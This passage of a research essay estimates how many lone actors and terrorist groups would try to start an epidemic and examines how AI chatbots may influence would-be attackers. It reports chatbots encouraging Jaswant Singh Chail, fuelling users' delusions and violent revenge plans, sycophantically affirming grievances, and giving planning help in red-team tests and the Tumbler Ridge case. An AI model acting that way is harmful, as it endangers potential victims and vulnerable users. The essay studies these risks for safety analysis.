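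In a 2016 al-Qaeda text, the strategist Abu Musab al-Suri came closer to endorsing contagion. He called biological agents morally justified and proposed giving enemy forces "temporary viral illnesses". This is a partial exception to the pattern because viruses can spread, but he had in mind soldiers who would recover.

Apocalyptic believers can turn the moral argument against killing people into an argument for it if they think that it saves the victims or purifies the world. An isolated individual has no cleric or council to forbid or approve an attack, and the lack of approval may matter to someone with doubts. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans states from having these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly continued its programme, so the treaty is weak evidence of what a government will refuse to do.

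### What al-Qaeda and the Islamic State pursued

Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have made choices that fit these motives. Righetti, drawing on earlier research and a United Nations investigation of the Islamic State, reports that both groups directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread between people, such as chemicals and anthrax. Even Harmouch, who considers al-Qaeda a more serious threat than most analysts do, describes past programmes involving chemicals, toxins, anthrax, and radiological and nuclear material, none of which is contagious.

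Technical difficulty is another possible explanation. HSToday quotes Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former commander of Britain's CBRN regiment, as saying that both groups experimented with biological weapons but found chemical ones much easier to make. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an academic comparison of the two programmes, attributes the use of such weapons to leaders' decisions, access to material and technical ability, of which only the first is a matter of motive. Harmouch gives most of the credit to American intelligence agencies, which broke up laboratories and killed or captured technical staff.

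Al-Qaeda's anthrax work is the best evidence that motive mattered as well. A group that used only chemicals might have lacked biologists, but al-Qaeda recruited some and had them work on a disease that does not spread from person to person. This evidence is only suggestive, because a leader who wanted a contagious weapon might still have started with anthrax if that was what the available scientists knew.

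### What Covid-19 changed

The COVID-19 pandemic showed al-Qaeda and the Islamic State what a contagious disease can do. In RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022), John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna examined what both groups said about the pandemic and found no causal link between it and any increased interest in biological weapons. They considered it unlikely, though possible, that either group would pursue such weapons, because the work is difficult and easier alternatives exist.

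The groups certainly paid attention to Covid-19. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda wrote with satisfaction that the economies of major nations lay "in ruin" and that their armies were "pinned down by an invisible enemy". Several of the texts that Harmouch cites as signs of renewed intent came out after the RAND study, between September 2022 and July 2023. They weaken any claim that al-Qaeda has lost interest in weapons of mass destruction. But the group had wanted such weapons since the 1990s, and the texts also recommend nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons, so they don't show that Covid-19 made it want contagious agents.

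Some jihadists urged people to spread the coronavirus, which is harder to reconcile with restraint. In May 2020 *Voice of Hind*, an English-language Islamic State magazine, told readers to infect as many unbelievers as possible. In April 2020 the media reported that Tunisian authorities had arrested two suspects over an alleged plot to infect members of the security forces. According to the *Introduction* to a later book on terrorism and the pandemic that Gunaratna co-wrote, the Islamic State and right-wing extremists in particular had shown that they intended to use the virus as a weapon.

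These calls show that the taboo against contagion is weak, at least among some propagandists. However, the virus was already everywhere, so spreading it added little to the danger facing the group's own supporters, and it required no scientists or money. An organisation that started a new epidemic would be responsible for all of the harm to its own side, and would have to work for years to do it. Willingness to spread a virus already in circulation is therefore poor evidence of willingness to start a new epidemic.

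### The Ebola discussions of 2026

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo raised the same question in 2026. In late October, *Ebola outbreak surpasses 10,000 cases in Congo as deaths near 5,000* (Rowe, 2026) reported that the outbreak was spreading faster than previous ones. HSToday's article from that summer says jihadists are "surely already asking" AI systems how to turn Ebola into a weapon.

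That is an inference, and the article quotes no jihadist doing so. The online discussion it documents from May and June 2026 was about toxins. On an encrypted platform popular with Islamic State supporters, one user asked others for documents about ricin and other poisons. The alleged Indian plot it cites also involved ricin, and no court has convicted the suspects. The closest thing to a statement about contagion is a 21 May infographic in the Islamic State's weekly newspaper, *Al-Naba*, which listed biological warfare with "poisons and viruses" among several types of war. Such a list is much weaker than an open announcement that the group intends to spread disease, though Stalinsky reads it as one.

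People can celebrate an outbreak, or urge unknown readers to make it worse, without committing anything. Asking for instructions is more serious because it suggests that someone might act, though many who ask will do nothing more. Preparation starts when people commit something they could lose, for instance by spending money, recruiting a specialist or risking arrest to get material. Of these three stages, the 2026 evidence about toxins reaches asking, or preparation if the Indian charges are true. The evidence about Ebola does not clearly reach even the first stage.

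The Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate, operates in one of the affected provinces, where fighting makes the outbreak harder to contain. Its presence there gives the group an opportunity most terrorists lack, but its fighters also have reason to fear the disease because they live in the area. HSToday cites no attempt by the group to spread the disease.

### Why the choice matters so much

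Contagion makes the result of an attack much less predictable and the worst case far worse. Suppose an attack infects 100 people. If the disease cannot spread, the total stays at 100. If each infected person infects two others, the total passes 200,000 after ten more rounds of infection. If each infects an average of only 0.5 others, the outbreak dies out at about 200 infections. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone actor is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The central estimate is more than 4,000 times the known death toll of all the attacks in START's database combined.

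Most of the risk of millions of deaths therefore comes from the few actors who would be willing to release a contagious agent, even if other attackers far outnumber them. So far, these actors have lacked skill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that Aum Shinrikyo hoped to obtain a contagious virus on a trip to Zaire, which suggests that some members would have been willing to release one. But the cult attacked several targets with a supposed toxin that had failed to kill mice in the cult's own tests. The members of RISE, another such group, had largely taught themselves microbiology.

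A simple calculation shows why few groups would both accept contagion and have the necessary skill. If 5% of 100 groups meet each condition, and the two are unrelated, the expected number that meet both is 0.25. But the two may be related. Aum set out to recruit scientists to further its aims, and a group that strongly wants an epidemic has more reason than others to acquire the skill. The combination would also become more common if the skill became easier to get. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that powerful AI will have this effect by providing intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average.

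### What isolated individuals might choose

Most of this evidence comes from organisations, whose restraint depends heavily on having supporters, so it may reveal little about isolated individuals. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back.

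There are so few cases that even a complete absence of interest in contagious weapons would prove little. If 20 isolated individuals had seriously pursued biological weapons and none had wanted a contagious one, the true share who would want one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Those 20 would also have chosen when a contagious weapon seemed out of reach, so some might have settled for what they thought they could manage.

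Some evidence suggests that a few individuals would choose differently. Righetti cites work by Torres on online communities whose members discuss using pathogens and accept that bystanders would die. Like the Ebola discussions, this is only talk, but it shows that the idea does not repel everyone. Righetti also cautions that lone actors might not respond to a pandemic as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State did, and that heavy media coverage of a dangerous new virus could prompt several attempts at once. *Future Trajectories*, a chapter in Gunaratna's co-written book, warns that another dangerous and highly infectious disease might revive extremists' interest in bioterrorism.

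An epidemic would not bring the recognition or personal revenge that many mass shooters seem to want. Contagious agents would therefore appeal most to a small subset of potential attackers who hate humanity in general, don't need an audience and can wait. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

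## Estimating how many people would try

Estimating the risk from lone actors requires estimating how many would try to start an epidemic, but public records contain almost no such attempts. Analysts therefore infer the rate from reference classes, which are sets of comparable but more common past events. They give the rate per million person-years, where one person-year is one person observed for one year. If three people in a population of 10 million attempt something over three years, the rate is 3 ÷ 30 million, or 0.1 per million person-years.

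Righetti counts people as trying only if they spend at least a month in a given year on serious work towards a virus that would spread. This excludes people who only tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet. He compares four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Attempts per million person-years | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past CBRN cases | About 0.01, for science graduates | Reasonable guess |
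| Plots to kill a US president | About 0.1 | Reasonable guess |
| Surveys of extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower bound |
| Surveyed experts and forecasters | 1 to 100 for biologists with doctorates, 0.01 to 100 for science graduates | Upper bound |

### Past cases and assassination plots

Righetti's first estimate starts from the 13 individuals in START's database who pursued a biological agent other than a toxin between 1993 and 2024. At least half of those whose education is known had a degree, so he attributes 6.5 cases to science graduates. He counts about 21 million such graduates with enough money, or 630 million person-years over 30 years, which gives a rate of 0.01 cases per million person-years. Many of the 13 may never have wanted a contagious agent, but he assumes that unrecorded cases roughly offset this.

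For the second estimate, Righetti looked at rare kinds of violence with better records and settled on plots to assassinate a US president. His main text gives 32 plots in 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million person-years, which he rounds to 0.1.

That figure appears to be a mistake. According to the appendix, the 32 plots took place since the Second World War, among an average of 175 million American adults. Over about 79 years that is 13.8 billion person-years, so the rate is 0.0023 plots per million person-years, or one per 430 million. The main text seems to have mistaken the number of person-years per plot for the total number of person-years. A comparison with mass shootings also suggests an error. The appendix counts 845 of them in the United States between 1976 and 2018, which also works out at 0.08 per million person-years, and plots against presidents cannot be as common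 as mass shootings.

The corrected rate is about 35 times lower than the published one, which puts both estimates based on actual events at 0.01 or less. Any higher figure depends on the assumption that most attempts never become public.

### Beliefs and expert opinion

The third approach starts with the number of people who hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, such as apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity or radical environmentalism. Righetti had no direct polling, so he compared the sizes of related online forums and internet search volumes with those for mainstream movements. He concluded that between 0.05% and 0.5% of American adults might sympathise. He then estimated how many of them accept violence, how many of those act on it in a given year, and how many of the resulting attempts would involve a pandemic agent. His median estimate is one attempt every ten years among 210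 million adults, or about 0.0005 per million person-years.

The weakest step in the estimate is the share of people who act, which Righetti puts at between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 a year. The higher figure is based on Americans who joined foreign jihadist groups. Joining a group takes far less skill than making a virus and gives a person comrades, so the figure is a generous estimate of how many isolated people would act. Righetti still calls the overall result a lower bound, because many attackers have no ideology.

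The expert figures come from a 2025 survey by Bridget Williams and colleagues, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In it, 46 specialists and 22 forecasters estimated what share of people with expert training, and what share of others, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create a weapon meant to kill more than 10,000 people. By Righetti's summary, a typical answer was about 10 per million for people with expert training and 0.1 per million for others, but answers varied by several orders of magnitude. Two respondents said one in 1,000. If that were true of biologists with laboratory doctorates, about 150 of them would start work on such a weapon every year.

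Even the typical answer is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. At 10 per million, 1.5 of the world's 150,000 such biologists would start each year. With Righetti's estimates of how many would succeed, that implies about a 4% annual chance of an epidemic from this group alone. Yet the median expert in the same survey put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. That question was about a larger epidemic, with 100,000 deaths, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People find it very hard to choose between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million when they have never seen a case.

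Forecasters have also both underestimated and overestimated AI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that its survey respondents did not expect certain AI capabilities before 2030, although some already existed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that in a later trial, AI helped novices with laboratory tasks less than most respondents had predicted. Tests exposed these errors, but nobody can run a trial to find out how many people want to start an epidemic.

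### Rates by education

Righetti gives the events more weight than the survey and chooses a separate rate for each of three groups. The last column below shows each rate multiplied by the size of its group, but his own model applies the rates only to people who could succeed.

| Group | People with enough money | Would try, per million per year | Range | Implied attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
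| Biologists with laboratory doctorates | 150,000 | 0.3 | 0.03–3 | 0.045 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.03 | 0.003–0.3 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.01 | 0.003–0.3 | 2 |

If the rates hold for whole groups, between two and three people a year start work on an epidemic weapon somewhere in the world, nearly all of them without the skill to finish. That would be about 80 people over 30 years, compared with the 13 in START's database. Either the public record misses most attempts or the rates are too high. Righetti's appendix supports the view that the rates are too high. It ends with a best guess of one in a billion, a thirtieth of the rate he uses for science graduates, and he does not explain the difference.

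He ranks biologists highest because they are more aware that such a weapon is possible, and more likely to try because they are more likely to succeed. He also cites Bruce Ivins. The 13 cases offer some support for ranking science graduates above everyone else. If graduates account for about half of the cases but there are only a tenth as many of them as other people with enough money, their rate is roughly ten times higher. But this estimate rests on a handful of people, and the education of about half of the 13 is unknown.

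Six specialists and five forecasters reviewed the estimates, and several disputed the ranking. Four argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, for instance because they tend to be better off and less prone to religious extremism. Two argued the opposite, and one suggested that cuts to American science funding might be making researchers more susceptible. The median forecaster gave higher rates for all three groups. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before answering, so their broad agreement with his totals supports them less than independent estimates would have.

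The ranking strongly affects who seems dangerous. Righetti's central estimates are that 22,000 biologists, 100,000 science graduates and 49,000 others could make and release a virus. At his rates, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is about 1%, and biologists account for two-thirds of it. If everyone had the science graduates' rate, the chance would be about 0.5%, and biologists would account for an eighth of it.

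### How long people persist

Righetti's estimates of persistence follow a simple rule: half of those remaining drop out each time the total time spent doubles.

| Time spent | Share of those who spend one month | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

Under this rule, people who have already lasted a long time are less likely to quit in the next month. If the same proportion gave up every month, 32% at three months would fall to about 0.2% at a year, a fortieth of Righetti's figure. He chose the rule because curves of this shape fit most of his data well.

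The most relevant data come from Rose Hadshar, who used public reports to estimate how long the planning took in 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War. Six lasted at least three months, five at least six months, three at least a year and one at least two years. Hadshar also examined 14 lone-actor plots after September 2001, mostly involving explosives, and one of them lasted a year. Many of these plots ended in arrest, so some of the plotters might otherwise have persisted for longer. But people who lose interest after a few weeks rarely come to anyone's attention, so the recorded plots overstate how persistent would-be attackers are in general.

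Righetti also used a study of lone attackers' preparations, such as weapons training and raising money, and judged how much effort each took. In his survey, he asked about persistence directly. His main text gives figures of about 35% lasting three months and 5% lasting a year, while his appendix gives 50% and 8% for the same survey. In the dieting study he used as a rough check, about 44% of participants were still taking part after six months, and in a study of New Year's resolutions, 48% said they were still keeping theirs after a year. Dieters do not risk prison, but they may care less about their goal than a committed attacker does.

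With Righetti's rates, about 0.6 science graduates would start each year and 8% of them would continue for a year, so roughly one person every 20 years would do both. Using the range for persistence alone, the estimate varies from one person every six years to one every 80.

### Missing plots and waves

Police may stop a plot without publicising it, and US state and local authorities do not have to report every ideologically motivated plot they disrupt. Some specialists think the public record undercounts ricin plotters by a factor of 30 or more. If it undercounts would-be epidemic attackers by as much, the estimate of 0.01 per million would rise to at least 0.3 per million.

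New cases do not settle how many people would try to cause an epidemic. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man in the autumn of 2026. He has not been convicted, and he is charged with possessing a toxin that cannot spread between people. His case would add one to the public count of ricin incidents, but it may have no bearing on how many people want an epidemic. An analyst would have to guess whether he would have chosen a contagious agent if he could, and with so few cases, one such guess can substantially change the estimated rate.

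In the main text, Righetti treats past CBRN cases as equivalent to about two attempts in 30 years. Even if that count were complete, chance alone means the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 attempts per 30 years, at 95% confidence. This thirtyfold range assumes that attempts happen independently and at a steady rate.

Attacks come in waves, partly because attackers imitate one another. An accurate long-term average could therefore be a very poor forecast for the next five years. If the first widely publicized attempt by a lone attacker led to four imitations, a forecast based on the few earlier attempts would have missed them.

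*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened, while insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. Separating the two jobs could keep people from judging a disaster more likely because it is vividly described. The method is more promising for finding overlooked threats than for measuring intent, because epidemic terrorism is already a familiar scenario and underwriters would have the same few cases to work from as anyone else.

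Government agencies may be able to make better estimates because they know about plots that never became public. A count of people who had spent a month or more on such a plot, even without names or details, would be more useful than another survey. It would still miss anyone the authorities had not noticed.

### When success looks easier

Many risk models treat the number of attempts and the chance of success as separate quantities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies annual attack frequency by the probability of success and the harm per attack, and represents AI's effect as an increase in the probability of success. This method is simple, but it leaves out people who would try only because success had become more likely.

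Models of cyberattacks have included that effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that, across nine scenarios, AI contributed to risk through the number of attackers and attempts as well as the chance of success and the damage done. Its numbers are tentative. An attacker also usually loses much less from a failed cyberattack than from a year of failed work on a virus, so people may be slower to respond to better odds of success when the attack is biological.

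The dependence matters because the two effects multiply. If AI makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed and the number of attempts stays the same, successful attacks become ten times as common. If the number of attempts also doubles, successful attacks become twenty times as common. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10% and their intent is unchanged. They stay below 33,000 if the share of graduates with intent rises to one per million and success is unchanged. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

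Righetti assumes that a strong AI assistant would make science graduates 11 times as likely to succeed and double their attempts. His estimates for people with different levels of education imply a larger increase in attempts. He thinks biologists are about 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed and 10 times as likely to try. If graduates' willingness to try rose with their chance of success in the same way, they would make about six times as many attempts. That is probably too high, because biologists also differ from graduates in what they know about and have access to. But doubling is also a guess, and three reviewers thought it was too speculative to assume any increase in intent.

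Researchers can measure how much AI helps volunteers in a laboratory, but they have no similar measure of its effect on intent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends asking experts to use evidence such as test scores to estimate changes in each part of a risk model. For intent, the experts would be using a score for scientific ability to guess who would want to kill thousands of people. A safety assessment that assumed AI doesn't change intent would avoid that guess but probably understate the risk.

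People may also misjudge their chances of success. Most of Parry and colleagues' respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, and a would-be attacker could easily make the same mistake. Attempts might then rise before anyone had become more capable, and the first sign would be more failed plots.

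## AI chatbots as an influence on would-be attackers

A chatbot might affect a person's intent to carry out an attack in four ways: by making an attack look achievable, agreeing with a grievance, reinforcing a delusion, or taking the place of human company. There is some evidence about each, but almost all of it concerns opinions, feelings or chatbot output. The best-documented attackers used guns, knives, explosives or a crossbow, not CBRN weapons.

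### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021 a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

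*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes some of these messages. On 5 December Chail told the chatbot he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 22 December he asked if he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that he could. Two days later it agreed that they would be united in death. But earlier in the month it had told him that his purpose was to live.

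Chail had formed his plan long before he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. By then he had applied for police and army jobs partly to get closer to the royal family, searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" and bought the crossbow. He wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, when India was under British rule.

A psychiatrist who treated Chail thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal feelings made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot seemed to have given. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think Chail was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack and was deluded in believing that he was talking to an angel through the app. But Chail had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill, so Hilliard held him significantly responsible.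 He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

On this evidence, the chatbot did not give Chail his motive. It may have made him more willing to die, since he told a psychiatrist that joining Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motivating factor. It may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police he surrendered because he remembered the message that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation.

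### Grievances and delusions

Chatbots often agree with users even when the user is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested its effects in ordinary quarrels. In one experiment, 804 people considered hypothetical disputes. In another, 800 discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Agreement made people less inclined to repair the relationship and more inclined to rely on the AI. Participants in the second experiment answered immediately after an eight-round conversation, so their answers do not show how long the effect lasts. Being unwilling to repair a relationship is also very different from wanting to kill strangers, although many mass shooters start with a personal grievance.

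*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the think tank ISD, looked at more extreme grievances. Analysts posed as users who ranged from curious to ready to act, talked to ten chatbots about Jews, women and migrants, and rated 1,800 responses for risk. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe social network Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. The other nine did so about once in 30 responses, and their average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 out of five as conversations went on.

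Companion apps tended to do worse than general-purpose chatbots. Nomi mainly affirmed the user's view without challenging it in 49% of its responses and Replika in about 42%, compared with 3–7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. No real extremists took part, so the study shows what a vulnerable person might read but not how they would react.

Delusions can lead to violence more directly, because a chatbot might confirm a belief that makes killing seem necessary. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. It is unclear how often they encouraged it, because the paper reports both 33.3% and 17%.

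One of the 19 users studied wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. The researchers chose these users because they had been harmed, so the study's percentages don't describe chatbot users in general. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, now an old model.

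Severe delusions can also make a long technical project harder to complete. This is not a reliable safeguard, since Chail continued preparing as he became psychotic.

### Company and confidence

Friends and relatives can talk someone out of violence, but a person who prefers a chatbot may spend less time with them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared an AI designed to agree with users to one designed to stay neutral. The agreeable AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. The study looked at people's social lives and did not examine violence.

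Chail wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai, so the chatbot may have become his only confidant. But he was already isolated before he downloaded the app. His twin sister had left for university in 2020 and his grandmother had died.

A chatbot could also replace an extremist recruiter. Islamic State members in conflict zones used to contact potential attackers online and coach them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* that some lone actors now turn to chatbots for that support. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, has warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", according to GNET. An attacker who relies on a chatbot instead of a recruiter loses an experienced adviser but has one fewer contact who might be an informer.

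The last route, making an attack feel achievable, has the least direct evidence. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings across 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. In *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, Chopra quotes CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, as saying a user can go within minutes "from a vague violent impulse to a more detailed, actionable plan".

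The test supports the claim about plans but not the idea that having a plan strengthens the impulse to attack, because the researchers had no such impulse. The effect is plausible for biological weapons, which most people assume they could not make, but less so for shootings and stabbings, which people have long known they could carry out. The cases so far may therefore provide little evidence about this effect, even if it turns out to matter for CBRN weapons.

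### Cases from 2025 and 2026

By late October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, had identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* focuses on how attackers used AI in their operations, so the count does not show how often a chatbot affected someone's motive. DW cites analysts at the publication Militant Wire who saw a notable rise in AI-assisted planning in 2025.

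| Case | Did AI influence the motive? | Did AI help with planning? |
|---|---|---|
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | No evidence that it did | Dukić and colleagues list it as a case of AI use in planning |
| Mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Unclear, despite months of chats about mass violence | Yes, according to a press investigation |
| Alleged school plot in Montreal, August 2026 | Police suspect an extremist ideology and have not blamed AI for it | Police allege that it may have |
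| Alleged plot by a North Carolina woman to murder her husband | A lawsuit alleges that it did | The same lawsuit alleges that it did |

The 18-year-old Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people at home and at a school. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the magazine Mother Jones found months of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about mass violence, in which the chatbot gave practical advice. The conversations are good evidence of help with planning but weaker evidence about motive, because someone who already meant to attack would have had reason to ask the same questions.

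The North Carolina case is the only one of the four in which anyone has alleged both kinds of influence. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit claiming that ChatGPT fuelled the woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for killing him. The claims are unproven, and the alleged target was one person. Private grievances are also behind some of the less deadly cases. In one, a former Goldman Sachs analyst received eight years' probation over threats to his ex-girlfriend, after OpenAI reported his chats to the FBI (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* (2026)).

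A chatbot's help with planning is easier to document than its influence on motive. Questions about a target, or about explosions in the case of the Palm Springs bomber, are plain evidence of planning. But when someone's views harden gradually, investigators may be unable to separate the chatbot's influence from what the person already believed.

### How far AI can change people's minds

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

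The hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on the policy, those effects would be roughly 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.057 standard deviations.

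Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect only immediately afterwards. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that promoted a favourable view of it. Participants shifted towards that view by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of the shift remained three weeks later.

AI can also promote false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first of four experiments, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The researchers then immediately corrected the false claims, which brought belief to about 6 points below where it had started. The experiment therefore can't show how long the false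 belief would have lasted without a correction. Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

A person with an obsessive grievance is unlike most of these participants. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could bring up its subject only when the conversation gave it a chance, but someone obsessed with an enemy may raise the subject every day. A chatbot would also only need to keep agreeing with that person, not change their mind. But someone who is already certain can't become much more convinced.

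None of these experiments tested whether AI makes people more likely to attack anyone. The closest is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), which measured support for political violence after the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk. An AI that argued against conspiracy theories about the murder had no effect on that support, which was already close to the bottom of the scale. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) tested AI agents rather than people, and found that persuasion slightly increased their support for violent protest after about ten turns of conversation.

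An experiment of ordinary size could not detect a change in intent to cause an epidemic. At Righetti's rate of 0.03 per million for science graduates, researchers would need to study about 33 million graduates to expect one to try in a given year.

### Is radicalisation too social for a chatbot?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in CTC Sentinel that becoming a terrorist is a complicated process that depends on other people, and that technology assists but rarely causes it. They draw on decades of research into media effects, which suggests that people ignore most messages, resist many of the rest, and interpret what remains through their existing beliefs and relationships. Earlier fears that precisely targeted political messages would sway whole populations proved greatly exaggerated. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin accept that a radicalising chatbot is conceivable, but say nobody has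 shown how to automate such a messy process.

Dukić and colleagues think a chatbot influences people differently from a video or a post because it answers one person in private, adapts to what that person says, and may never disagree. Earlier ISD research found that one-to-one interactions matter more to radicalisation than general exposure to extremist material. On this view, even if the sceptics are right that radicalisation is social, they could be wrong about chatbots, because some users treat a chatbot as a friend. Dukić and colleagues concede that little data links such conversations to action.

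They also use Chail as their model case, and say that through long interaction with Sarai his fantasy grew into a belief that killing the Queen was moral. That account does not fit the court's chronology well, because Chail had planned the killing for months and had known Sarai for just over three weeks.

The experiments give each side some support. Velez and colleagues' results fit the sceptics' view that people pay little attention to most messages, but the conspiracy experiments show that a single focused conversation can shift beliefs considerably. Together with the cases, the experiments suggest that chatbots are more likely to strengthen an existing intent than to create one.

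Encouragement from a chatbot could still matter for CBRN weapons, because so few would-be attackers persist. If a constantly encouraging chatbot raised the share who last a year from 8%, Righetti's estimate, to 16%, twice as many people would get that far, even if no more people started. Nobody has measured whether chatbots have this effect.

### Chatbots that dissuade

In the CCDH and CNN test, Anthropic's chatbot Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped the supposed attackers in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Meta said it had fixed the problem, and several of the companies have since released new models, so the ranking may be out of date. Dukić and colleagues also found that Claude was the only chatbot that consistently calmed conversations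 down.

These results show that a chatbot can be designed to discourage violence, but they don't show that this works on someone who intends to commit it. The best evidence that AI can talk people out of a belief comes from studies of conspiracy theories, which often feature in extremist ideologies. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran one experiment with 472 people within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and another with 1,042 people within days of Kirk's murder in September 2025. In both, people who talked to an AI that argued against their theory lowered their belief in it by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to an AI about something unrelated.

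Evidence on how long this lasts is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman was again found near Trump. People who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no measurable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a new attack on a church, although general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower.

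People may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that challenged it, and thought its arguments were better. A would-be attacker who dislikes being challenged can switch to another chatbot. Chail seems to have listened to Sarai because he was attached to it. Companion apps are built to create that attachment, but they were generally less likely to challenge users in Dukić and colleagues' tests.

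## Accomplices, leaked intentions and the detection of plots

A plotter who recruits a helper risks exposing the plot. The helper could inform the police, refuse and tell someone else, boast to a friend, or already be under surveillance. Frightened recruits reported RISE to the authorities, and the person Michail Chkhikvishvili asked to poison children was an undercover FBI employee. If AI can provide the help instead, some plots may no longer carry this risk.

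### How the risk of exposure grows

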